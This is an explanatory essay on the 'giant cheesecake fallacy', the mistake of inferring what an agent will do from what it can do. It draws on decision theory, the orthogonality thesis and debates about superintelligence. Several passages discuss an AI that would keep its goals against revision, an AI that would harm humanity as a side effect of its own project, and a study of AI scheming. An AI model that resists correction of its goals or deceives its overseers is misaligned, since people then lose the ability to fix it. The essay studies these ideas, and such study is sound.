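# Does being able to produce something valued make it an agent's priority?

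## What is the giant cheesecake argument?

The giant cheesecake fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a powerful agent will produce something because it could. (An agent here is anything that chooses among courses of action, such as a person, a firm, a civilisation or an AI system.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, described the mistake in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He was writing about AI, but people also reason this way about the far future, especially about space. A civilisation with enough technology could settle other star systems and turn their matter and energy into computers or inhabited worlds. From this, people may conclude that it would do so, that it would care about doing so more than anything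 else, or that it should. These are separate conclusions, and the cheesecake argument directly addresses only the first.

### The argument

Yudkowsky uses the giant cheesecake argument to illustrate the fallacy of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, without considering its motives. An imagined enthusiast argues that technology will one day let us build minds far beyond human intelligence, and that how large a cheesecake you can make obviously depends on how intelligent you are. The enthusiast concludes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. Yudkowsky answers that this depends on whether the superintelligence wants to make them.

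Written out with the missing line restored, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence could fill the future with giant cheesecakes.
2. (It would choose to.)
3. So the future will be full of giant cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky does not dispute line 1, and lines 1 and 2 together do support line 3. But line 1 alone would support many incompatible conclusions. A machine that could cover the land with cheesecakes could presumably also cover it with teapots or forest, or leave it alone. It cannot do all of these with the same land, so its ability to do each of them cannot determine which one it does.

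Suppose that giant cheesecakes will exist only if the superintelligence sets out to make them. Then the probability that they will exist is the probability that it tries, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds if it tries. More intelligence raises the probability of success, at most to one, but the probability that it tries could still be anything. Most people would put that probability close to zero for city-sized cheesecakes.

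The cheesecake argument is a good illustration because its error is obvious. The error is harder to spot in serious arguments, and an earlier passage in the chapter suggests why. Yudkowsky recalls pulp science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find a human attractive, because the artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her that didn't depend on who was looking. The same mistake would explain why an argument leaves out the premise about motive. If something seems plainly worth having, or plainly what a machine would do, we don't stop to ask who wants it.

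Yudkowsky also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. People still tended to picture the computer in human terms, though less strongly than another group did with God in matching stories. This is indirect evidence at best, because the God stories, as he describes them, tested whether people imagined a mind in one place doing one task at a time, rather than whether they attributed human desires to it.

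The passage exists in more than one wording. The draft of Yudkowsky (2006) is dated 31 August of that year, and the printed text follows it almost word for word. *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, quotes the chapter. The entry on the site's former wiki, *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, is worded differently, with two examples instead of the chapter's three and an added line about Moore's Law, the long fall in the cost of computing power. Cheaper computing would make the cheesecakes easier to produce, so the added line strengthens the premise about ability but does not show that an agent would want to make them.

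### His three examples

After the cheesecakes Yudkowsky gives three arguments that people do make about AI, and in each he writes the unstated premise in brackets.

One argument on Yudkowsky's list is that a sufficiently powerful AI could overcome any human resistance and wipe out humanity, and therefore we should not build AI. The missing premise is that the AI would decide to do so. Yudkowsky includes this argument even though he is one of the most prominent people to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He says that these arguments commit the fallacy when "considered in isolation without supporting argument", so someone could fix this one by supporting the missing premise.

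Yudkowsky's own later case tries to supply the missing premise. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, reports an interview in which Yudkowsky compared humans to ants whose heap lies where people want a skyscraper. The builders kill the ants only as a side effect of putting up the building. This gives the AI a motive of sorts, a large project of its own combined with indifference to whoever is in the way. The premise then only has to be that the AI decides on something that would wipe out humanity and doesn't care about that result, not that it sets out to wipe out humanity. The argument now has the premise it lacked, though one can doubt whether that premise is true, since a superintelligence might not have such a project or be so indifferent.

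The hopeful example has the same structure: a sufficiently powerful AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives, and therefore we should build AI. Again, the unstated premise is that the AI would decide to do so. I suspect most readers overlook this premise more easily because curing disease is what they would want an AI for. The natural defense of it is that the builders would give the AI this aim. Yudkowsky thinks this is where builders are likely to go wrong. He imagines researchers who make a program intelligent and merely assume, with no detailed idea of how, that it will also be friendly.

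In the remaining example, computers become cheap enough that AI can do most jobs more easily than people can, and a powerful enough AI surpasses us even at mathematics, engineering, music and art. Humans then have nothing to do, and starve or watch television. The unstated premise is that the AI will decide to do those jobs, which assumes that it chooses its own work. If companies own the systems and put them to work, the relevant motive is the companies', and they have an obvious one in lower costs. This may make the missing motive easier to supply here than in the other two examples. But motive is only the premise that Yudkowsky singles out, and the argument has other gaps. People might go on making music that a machine could make better, and whether they starve depends on who gets what the machines produce.

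Yudkowsky deliberately includes examples of both benefit and harm. Just before the cheesecake passage, he says that people who underestimate AI underestimate its possible benefits as well as its possible harms, and that he chose the chapter's title for that reason. Greater ability makes both outcomes larger but isn't evidence of which to expect. A reader who dismisses the extinction argument because nobody has shown that an AI would want to kill us must therefore also dismiss the medical argument, if it rests on ability alone, because nobody has shown that the AI would want to cure us.

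Nor does Yudkowsky want people to fill the gap with a general statement about what "AIs" want. The range of possible minds is too wide for that, in his view; two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. His model is the civil engineer, who doesn't try to predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30-ton vehicles and instead designs one bridge that will. By that standard, a good reason to expect a certain motive has to say something about how a particular agent came to be and how it works. (He also concedes that treating capability and motive as separate things is itself a human-centred simplification, if a useful one.)

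### The AI that could rewrite its own goals

Two pages later, Yudkowsky describes a less obvious form of the fallacy. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean both an AI whose makers have given it specified motivations and the techniques needed to make one. People often tell him that Friendly AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could edit its own source code and break any constraints its makers had put there.

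Yudkowsky grants that an AI with free access to its own code could, in principle, change its goals, but it doesn't follow that it has a motive to do so. He says he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because at present he prefers that people not die.

Someone deciding whether to take the pill has to judge the results by the values they have now. By those values, a future self who enjoys murder is likely to bring about something terrible. The future self would be pleased with the change, but that counts for little because the future self isn't the one deciding. So a person who understands what the pill does has a reason to refuse it. This goes further than the cheesecake example, because a superintelligence with no interest in cheesecake merely lacks a reason to bake, while an agent that cares about its present goals has a reason not to change them.

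The 2006 draft includes a related passage that the printed chapter omits. When challenged about the alien, the magazine illustrator replies that advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to like soft human skin. Yudkowsky asks whether they would want to, and says that an insect-like alien that liked hard exoskeletons would not want to lose that taste. He calls the reply a fallacy at one remove, because the illustrator no longer assumes that the alien starts with the human taste but still assumes that it would choose to acquire it.

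The pill example counters the claim that an AI able to rewrite its goals is bound to do so, but it doesn't rule out that some agents would. A smoker might gladly take a pill that removed the desire to smoke, because that desire conflicts with other things the smoker wants. An AI with conflicting aims could be in a similar position. The example also concerns only deliberate change. Yudkowsky himself immediately asks what happens if an agent makes a mistake while modifying itself. Such a mistake could change the agent's goals even if it had no motive to change them. He tentatively suggests that an AI might check each change by formal proof, as engineers already do for chips with 155 million transistors, because a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He does not develop the idea.

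If an agent tends to protect whatever goals it has, an AI whose makers accidentally gave it bad goals would protect those too. The pill example is therefore reassuring about Friendly AI only if the makers got the goals right beforehand.

### Four terms and three inferences

By "capability", Yudkowsky means roughly *capacity*, which is what an agent would bring about if it tried. A *motive* is whatever in the agent selects one achievable outcome over another, and it need not involve feelings. A chess program that searches for winning moves has a motive in this sense, because the search selects some positions over others.

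*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on whether present-day AI systems scheme against their users, makes a similar distinction between capability, which is being able to perform an act, and propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A system might deceive someone when a tester instructs it to but show no inclination to deceive otherwise. Another might repeatedly try to prevent something but lack the means to succeed.

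An agent's *priority* is the outcome that gets the largest share of its effort or resources, so an agent can sincerely want something without making it the priority. *Expansion* is the settling or use of space and matter beyond an agent's home planet. *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, illustrates the difference between expanding and making expansion the priority. Two advanced civilisations begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about enlarging their territory as fast as possible. Both civilisations can expand and do, but only the Locusts do everything else for the sake of expansion. An astronomer who saw only the spread of settled stars might be unable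 to tell which civilisation was which.

With those terms in place, the conclusions that people draw from capacity come apart into three inferences.

The cheesecake fallacy, in the strict sense, is to conclude from an agent's ability to produce something that it will produce it. The missing premise is about motive. For example, the argument that a civilisation able to expand into space will do so also needs some reason to think it would choose to.

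Suppose the superintelligence does like cheesecake. That answers Yudkowsky's objection, and we may well expect it to make some. But we still can't conclude that it will put most of its resources into cheesecake, because it may like other things better, or one cheesecake may be enough. We would also need to know how much the agent values additional amounts of the thing, compared with whatever else it could do with the same resources. This question is hardest for a civilisation that values happy lives and could have vastly more of them by settling other stars.

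One form of the argument concludes that an agent ought to produce something because it could. This conclusion is about what the agent has reason to do, or would be wrong not to do. It doesn't predict what the agent will do, since agents may ignore what they ought to do. Knowing what the agent wants isn't enough to support the conclusion, because people sometimes ought to do what they have no wish to do. The argument needs a moral premise, such as that one must always bring about the best result one can.

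Yudkowsky objected to inferring that an AI will do something from the fact that it could. His first two examples end with "should", but the word applies to the people deciding whether to build the AI, and their duty depends on a forecast of what it would do. He doesn't ask whether the AI ought to use its powers, or whether something it valued would be its top priority. Showing that an agent has the motive to do something answers his objection but leaves both questions open.

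## Where do ability and value enter a decision?

The standard model in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they should, separates what an agent can do from what it wants. The model shows where the cheesecake argument is missing a premise about motive. In the model, ability does influence what an agent tries to do, but only if the agent already values the result to some degree.

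### The expected-utility model

The model has three parts: the actions the agent can take (its *feasible set*), the probability of each outcome given each action, and a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number showing how much the agent prefers it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, works through a small case. Your sister has pneumonia, and you can give her penicillin or not. She survives with probability 0.9 if you do and 0.3 if you don't. You assign a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. To score an action, you multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

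EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Here A is an action, O is an outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Giving the penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3. This score is the action's *expected utility*, and an agent that fits the model takes the action with the highest score.

An agent's abilities determine which actions it can take and how likely each outcome is, while its values determine the utility of each outcome. Suppose a murderer has the same penicillin as you but assigns a utility of 1 to your sister's death and 0 to her survival. For the murderer, withholding the penicillin has an expected utility of 0.7 and giving it has 0.1, so the murderer, with the same abilities as you, does the opposite and withholds it.

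An agent chooses based on the probabilities it believes, and its real ability then affects what happens. Yudkowsky points out that someone who believed penicillin causes pneumonia would see no value in giving it. Similarly, an agent that underrates its own skill may never attempt something it would have done well.

The utilities belong to whole outcomes. Yudkowsky says that if saving his sister with penicillin would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while but wouldn't give it to her. He can still value her life for its own sake, because "she lives and the Earth survives" and "she lives and the Earth is gone" are different outcomes, and he can rank them differently.

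The agent doesn't have to do any of these sums. In *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein (2012) describes a worker who always works for half of his waking hours, out of habit. He behaves just like someone trying to maximise his hours of leisure multiplied by his earnings, though Rubinstein can't imagine a reasonable person consciously doing that. Economists also don't require preferences to be sensible, so a company director who consistently picks the strategy with the lowest profits counts as rational by their definition. Assuming that an agent is rational therefore doesn't supply the missing premise about motive, since a rational superintelligence might want cheesecakes, libraries, or only things that we wouldn't recognise as worth having.

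### A cheesecake or a library

Suppose an agent has time for one project. Baking produces a giant cheesecake with probability 0.9, and building produces a library with probability 0.6. A failed attempt is worth 0.

An agent that is indifferent to cheesecake assigns 0 to the cheesecake and 10 to the library. Baking then scores 0 and building scores 6, so the agent builds the library. A better oven that made baking certain to succeed would not change this choice, because 1 × 0 is still 0.

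Suppose an agent likes cheesecake but likes libraries more, and assigns 5 to the cheesecake and 8 to the library. Baking scores 4.5 and building scores 4.8, so the agent builds. If baking becomes certain to succeed, its score rises to 5 and the agent bakes instead.

| Agent | Utility of cheesecake, library | Baking at 0.9 | Baking when certain | Building at 0.6 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
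| Indifferent | 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Builds in both cases |
| Fond | 5, 8 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.8 | Builds, then bakes |

The new oven changes the fond agent's action but not its utilities, which stay at 5 and 8, so the agent still prefers the library on the day it starts baking. Someone who saw only the switch might wrongly conclude that the agent had lost interest in libraries.

Greater ability makes an attempt more likely to succeed. It also makes the fond agent more likely to try, because an attempt is more worthwhile when success is more likely. No improvement in baking could make the indifferent agent more likely to try.

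If an agent's chance of success is 0.6 at building the library and 0.9 at baking the cheesecake, it bakes only if it values the cheesecake more than two-thirds as much as the library. With the better oven, which makes baking certain to succeed, it bakes if it values the cheesecake more than 60 per cent as much. The oven therefore changes the behaviour only of agents whose valuation lies in the narrow range between those two figures, such as the fond agent, at 62.5 per cent. A larger improvement would affect more agents. If the chance of baking successfully had started at 0.1, an agent would have baked only if it valued the cheesecake more than six times as much as the library, so certainty would have changed the choice of every agent between that level and 60 per cent.

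But the oven improves only baking, whereas the superintelligence in the cheesecake argument would presumably be better at almost everything. If building becomes certain too, the fond agent's scores are 5 and 8, and it goes back to building. Once every project is sure to succeed, the probabilities no longer distinguish between them and the utilities alone settle the choice. A general increase in ability therefore makes it more important to know what the agent values. (Real projects also differ in cost, and an agent can divide its resources among several of them.)

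### Wanting something for its own sake

The utilities in the example represent what the agent wants for its own sake. People also want things because they lead to something else, and those wants depend a lot on ability.

In Yudkowsky's essay, a shopper wants chocolate, so he picks up his car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he puts the keys away and orders a chocolate pizza. He wanted the keys and the drive only as a way to get chocolate, which he still wants even though he can no longer get it at the supermarket.

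In this example, the agent wants the chocolate for its own sake (a *terminal value*) and the keys for what they lead to (an *instrumental value*). Yudkowsky proposes treating the two as different data types, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that doesn't convert between them automatically. Terminal values belong in the utility function, but instrumental values don't appear in the simple model because its actions lead directly to outcomes.

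Instrumental values enter a decision when the agent works out the steps toward its goal. If getting into the car usually leads to the supermarket, however you get in, you can save effort by aiming first at getting into the car. A sensible planner drops this shortcut when it stops working, so someone who wants to drive to the supermarket won't get into the car by ripping off its door. Instrumental values therefore depend on the agent's beliefs about causes, and they change when those beliefs do, even if the utility function stays the same.

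Ability can change what an agent wants as a means to something it already values. An agent fond of cheesecake will want a lot of cream cheese once it has a new oven, and a civilisation that learned to turn starlight into something it already valued would start to want stars. The claim that ability doesn't change values is about terminal values, the things an agent wants for their own sake. The distinction is easy to miss because the English verb "want" covers both ends and means, as in "I want to save my sister" and "I want to give my sister penicillin".

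Yudkowsky also uses the data types against a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish. When a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher says she must have valued that choice above the others, so she was still serving herself. Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher has confused the expected utility of an action with the utility of an outcome. The mother's choice shows that the action had the highest expected utility for her, but not that the outcome she was aiming at was a state of her own mind. The fond agent is a simpler case of the same difference. When it switches, baking has the higher expected utility, although the library still has the higher utility.

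Yudkowsky separates the two types by design, to show how easy the distinction ought to be in principle, so none of this is evidence that real minds keep them apart. He thinks that human brains don't do it cleanly. Someone who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to human life and happiness.

The model omits a further distinction. Korsgaard (1983) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* that philosophers often conflate two questions about a good thing. The first is whether we value it as an end or as a means, which separates *final* from *instrumental* goods and roughly matches Yudkowsky's distinction. The second is where its goodness comes from. A thing is *intrinsically* good if it has its goodness in itself, and *extrinsically* good if its goodness comes from something else.

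These questions can have different answers. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness*, a 2009 post on the blog Philosophy, Etc., gives the example of people who value a memento because it connects them to someone they care about, and who value that connection in its own right. The memento is then an end for them, but an identical object with a different history wouldn't be. The traditional view was that valuing something for its own sake is the same as valuing it for its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, list Korsgaard among the philosophers who have attacked this view.

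Korsgaard contrasts G. E. Moore and Immanuel Kant on whether people's interest in a thing can make it good as an end. Moore held that final goodness doesn't depend on anyone's interest. Korsgaard sides with Kant, for whom rational choice can make a thing good. On either view, even if a galaxy full of happy people would be intrinsically good, it doesn't follow that an advanced civilisation would want to create one. If Moore is right, the galaxy could be good whether or not the civilisation cares about it. If Korsgaard is right, part of its goodness may come from someone's choosing it, and we can't assume that choice in advance. A utility function records what an agent prefers, and neither view of goodness determines that.

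### What it means to be able to do something

The earlier definition of capacity follows a well-known philosophical proposal, the *conditional analysis*, on which an agent can do something if it would do it on trying. David Hume and G. E. Moore both explained the freedom to act in roughly this way. Words like "can" and "able" have more than one sense, but this one was not invented to make the inference from ability to action fail.

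On this analysis, saying that a superintelligence can make a city-sized cheesecake means that it would make one if it tried. It might not try, so concluding that the cheesecake will exist is like concluding that a glass will break because it would break if dropped.

However, the analysis has serious problems. J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He tried and missed, so it isn't true that he would have holed it on that occasion if he had tried. Yet it seems right that he could have, and if so, the analysis is too strict. A natural repair is to replace "would" with a probability. A golfer who holes 95 such putts in 100 has the ability, even when he misses one. The expected-utility model already does this by giving the agent above a 0.9 probability of baking successfully.

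Keith Lehrer objected that the analysis can also be too permissive. He imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If this person chose to take one, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his hand, but he can't bring himself to choose it. By this analysis, he is able to take a sweet, though many people would say he isn't. Similarly, someone in a coma would raise her arm if she tried, because she would have to be awake to try, but she can't raise it now.

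Lehrer's case bears more directly on motive, because the obstacle is in the person's own psychology. One could require that the agent also be able to try, though this leaves the definition incomplete because it uses the word "able" again. If we accept the requirement anyway, being able to do something implies that the agent's psychology doesn't rule out trying, but not that the agent will try. Someone without the aversion may leave the sweets alone because he has just had lunch.

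The stricter meaning makes the cheesecake enthusiast's argument harder to defend. He would have to know something about the superintelligence's psychology before he could claim even that it *can* make the cheesecakes. His premise about ability would then include part of the missing premise about motive, and he would still have to defend that part.

The case also shows that the model's line between ability and value isn't always sharp. You could say the man doesn't have the option of taking a red sweet, or that he has it but gives it an enormous negative utility. Either way, he leaves the sweets. The division may be partly a choice of description for compulsions and phobias, but it seems clear enough for an agent that simply prefers libraries.

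### Do wants adapt to what an agent can have?

So far the utilities have stayed fixed while the options and probabilities changed, as economists usually assume. Rubinstein describes the rational man as someone who asks what is desirable and what is possible, then chooses the best of what is possible. *Aspiration Traps* (Heifetz and Minelli, 2015) describes the standard approach as assuming that people have clear preferences before they face any particular set of opportunities.

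People can have preferences about things they will never be able to do. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the example of what someone would prefer to do if he became emperor of Rome. People can likewise have opinions about whether to fill the galaxy with cities or leave it empty, long before anyone can do either.

The assumption that preferences don't depend on the available options can be tested. If it holds, an agent may choose a newly added option, but the addition shouldn't make it switch between two options it already had. For example, an agent that builds libraries might switch to baking after learning to bake giant cheesecakes, but it shouldn't switch to building roads, which it could already do. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call this property α and prove that, for a finite set of alternatives,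 choices fit a single ranking exactly when they have this property.

Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story in which someone breaks this rule for a good reason. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak, and he orders salmon. The waiter comes back to say that snails and frog's legs are also available. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that offers frog's legs probably has a good chef, so the steak is probably good. The extra options gave him information, which changes the probabilities in the model while his tastes stay the same.

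Their camera experiment is harder to explain in that way. They asked people to choose between a camera with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels and one with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels. They then added a camera with a rating of 8.1 and 7 megapixels, which is worse than the 9-megapixel camera on both counts. The 9-megapixel camera's share rose from 52 to 68 per cent, and the higher-rated camera's fell from 48 to 30 per cent. About 1,300 people answered each question. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that the extra camera drew attention to the one that beat it, or gave people a reason to prefer that one. So adding an option can change how people weigh the ones they already had. But this was an online question about two cameras that people liked about equally, and only 2 per cent chose the new camera.

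A more worrying possibility is that ability shapes what people want in the first place. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox that can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. Preferences that shift to fit what a person can have are *adaptive preferences*. Elster uses them to criticize a version of utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. This version measures welfare by whether people get what they want, so the fox loses nothing when someone keeps it from the grapes, because it already thinks they are too green. Elster asks why people's wants should decide what society gives them if people tend to lower their aspirations to what is possible.

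The fox's values may not have changed, though. Taken literally, the fox has a false belief about the grapes. In the model, it has lowered its probability that they are sweet, but it may like sweet grapes as much as ever. You could test this by letting it taste one. If it then wants the rest, it still valued sweet grapes. If it no longer wants even ripe grapes within reach, its limited ability has changed its utility function, and the separation between ability and value doesn't hold for that fox.

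In Elster's cases, people with fewer options come to want less. The argument from capacity to motive would require the reverse, that people come to want more as they become able to do more. This is plausible, since someone who has never left a village may have no wish to see the sea until there is a train.

Heifetz and Minelli show how such a process could work, using a model of someone who chooses how much education to get without foreseeing how it will change her outlook. She later divides her time between safe work, which pays 1, and risky work, which pays 2 in good times and less than 1 in bad times. Education raises what the risky work pays in bad times. In their numerical example, someone with no education correctly believes the chance of good times is 0.5 and puts no time into risky work. With a little education, she believes the chance is 0.7 and spends 47 per cent of her time on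 risky work. With the most education, those figures rise to 0.78 and 95 per cent.

In this model, greater ability goes with greater ambition because the person becomes more optimistic, and the link between education and optimism is built in. The way she values consumption doesn't change. Given the true odds, the moderately educated person would get a higher expected utility from safe work alone.

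A change of outlook doesn't always lead people to approve of the larger choice, either. Heifetz and Minelli call a choice *self-justifying* if the person doesn't regret it afterwards, given the attitudes she has by then. In their example, choosing no education or a little education is self-justifying. Choosing the most education isn't, even though it makes her happiest by her own estimate, because she becomes so optimistic that she thinks she paid too much for protection against bad times. A civilisation deciding whether to settle other stars might be in a similar position. It could be content afterwards whether it stayed or left, so we couldn't use its later attitude to predict which it would choose.

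Some direct evidence suggests that people want more when they have more. In surveys that began around 1970, the economist Bernard van Praag asked people what incomes they would consider good or bad, and people with higher incomes named higher figures. He called this "preference drift". It fits the idea that people get used to what they have and want more. But money is mostly a means to other things, and richer people may need more of it to keep up with richer neighbours, so the surveys don't show that getting richer gave anyone a new terminal value.

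People also don't always do what they are able to do, even when it could benefit them. Heifetz and Minelli cite work by the economist Esther Duflo on farmers in western Kenya who had tried fertiliser successfully on a small scale. Many still didn't use it on a large scale, although it could have substantially raised their standard of living. Duflo concluded that poverty changes how people make decisions, as well as limiting what they can afford.

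If wants do tend to grow with options, ability would help produce the motive that the cheesecake argument leaves out, and "they could, so they will come to want to" would have some support. But that inference would still depend on how a particular kind of agent forms its wants, and what holds for people may not hold for an AI. An agent that saw the change coming might also resist it, as Yudkowsky would refuse the pill that made him enjoy murder. Even if its wants did grow, the agent would have to come to want the thing in question more than everything else that the same technology makes possible.

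## Does what an agent can do tell us what it wants?

An agent's abilities don't logically determine what it wants, but they can be evidence of it. Similarly, someone who speaks fluent Welsh may never have been to Wales, but you would still guess that they had. The reliability of such a guess depends on how agents usually acquire the ability. Philosophers writing about AI have mostly argued about whether abilities logically determine wants, while people who test AI systems have had to deal with abilities as evidence.

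### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the logical point the *orthogonality thesis*. The thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal (a terminal value, in the last section's terms). By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

Bostrom argues that this skill can serve any goal. Planning how to count the grains of sand on a beach takes the same kind of reasoning as planning how to cure malaria. We can easily imagine a machine that plans brilliantly and wants only to count the sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

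David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If he was right, a very intelligent agent won't acquire a new final goal just by learning more facts. Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

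Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which agents are possible. It doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goal is equally likely, or that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. But if there could be a superintelligence with no interest in baking, that is enough to answer the cheesecake enthusiast, because "it could make giant cheesecakes" then doesn't entail "it would choose to".

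### Would a superintelligence think better of its goals?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI is dangerous rely on two different senses of "intelligence". Häggström (2021) sets out their objection and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

Müller and Cannon criticise an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They say that the first premise concerns *general* intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking that humans do, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They argue that a machine that surpassed us in every kind of thinking would also surpass us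 at ethics. It would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and would presumably find itself a better goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it would realise it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing all humans is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

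Häggström replies that the machine could certainly consider those thoughts but might not accept them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If the machine measures value only in games won, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". Killing everyone without changing the number of wins is then neither good nor bad, and a very intelligent machine would see that.

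Häggström gives a similar answer to the suggestion that the machine would revise its goal. A paperclip-making AI that considered preserving ecosystems instead would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. It would therefore usually keep its goal, much as Yudkowsky refuses the pill that would make him enjoy murder. Häggström does describe a case in which the AI would switch. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI agrees because switching will result in more paperclips.

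The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal" all along, rather than simply to make paperclips.

This answer protects the thesis but makes it less useful for prediction. If every apparent change of goal shows that the agent had a different goal all along, no behaviour could count against the thesis. Someone who had watched the machine make paperclips for ten years still couldn't tell which of the two goals it had. The answer also assumes that the agent has one definite final goal. Häggström leaves open whether humans have final goals, and suggests that we change our aims partly because we don't know clearly what we want. An AI with aims as muddled as ours might revise them on reflection, as Müller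 and Cannon expect. But their argument requires every superintelligence to do so, and Häggström's single-minded machine seems at least possible.

### Moral facts that motivate

Häggström's reply to the Go example assumes that "bad" means bad by the machine's own standard. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, would reject that assumption. Häggström considers two readings of "killing all humans is bad" that don't depend on the machine's goal. It could mean that killing everyone would result in more violations of the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave less pleasure in the world after subtracting suffering.

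A machine could accept either statement as true and keep playing Go, just as you can know that a hotel is the tallest in Dubai without wanting to stay there. So moral truth alone doesn't threaten the orthogonality thesis. The realist has to add that fully understanding a moral truth motivates anyone to act on it.

Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even then. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning. Similarly, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp moral facts.

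The realist can answer that an agent without that faculty isn't a superintelligence by the usual definition, because it doesn't surpass us in every kind of thinking. Even if that is right about the word, an agent could be very powerful through planning alone, and anyone predicting its behaviour would still have to allow for that possibility. Häggström accepts that moral realism leaves some questions about the argument unsettled.

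Even if the realist is right that every superintelligence would do what is good, we still couldn't infer its motives from its abilities. The machine would also be able to do bad and pointless things, and would choose the good ones because they were good. To predict that it would make giant cheesecakes, you would have to show that morality recommends making them.

### Knowing what we meant

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in a 2014 paper. He discussed a familiar story in which people build an AI to make humans happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip, ignoring their protests. Loosemore thought the story makes no sense. The machine is supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet it misreads a simple instruction despite overwhelming evidence of what its makers meant. He argued that a machine that reasoned so badly about this would reason badly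 about other things too, and wouldn't be much of a threat.

The usual answer, which Rob Bensinger gave in a 2013 post on LessWrong, is that a machine may understand what its makers meant and not care. Its understanding of them is a belief about the world, but it pursues the goal they actually gave it, which may not be the one they intended. Similarly, we understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and we use contraception anyway.

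This answer works if the makers fixed the goal separately from the machine's understanding. It is less convincing for an AI whose goal is to do what its makers mean, because understanding them better would help it do that. Loosemore's objection is a reason to think makers could use an AI's understanding in this way. It doesn't show that an AI would care what they mean just because it understands them.

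### Steering toward a target

Yudkowsky concedes that separating capability from motive is a human-centred simplification, and this applies to the whole debate. The separation comes from how we think about people, whom we imagine as having a set of skills and a separate set of desires that direct them. An AI may have no such parts. In his 2008 chapter, he offers a more neutral idea, the *optimization process*, meaning a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities.

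He imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will end up at the airport. If they had set out from a different house, they would have taken different turns to the same destination. You can recognise the target of such a process without knowing how it works inside, or whether it has anything like a desire. The description also fits natural selection, which produces wings and eyes without wanting anything.

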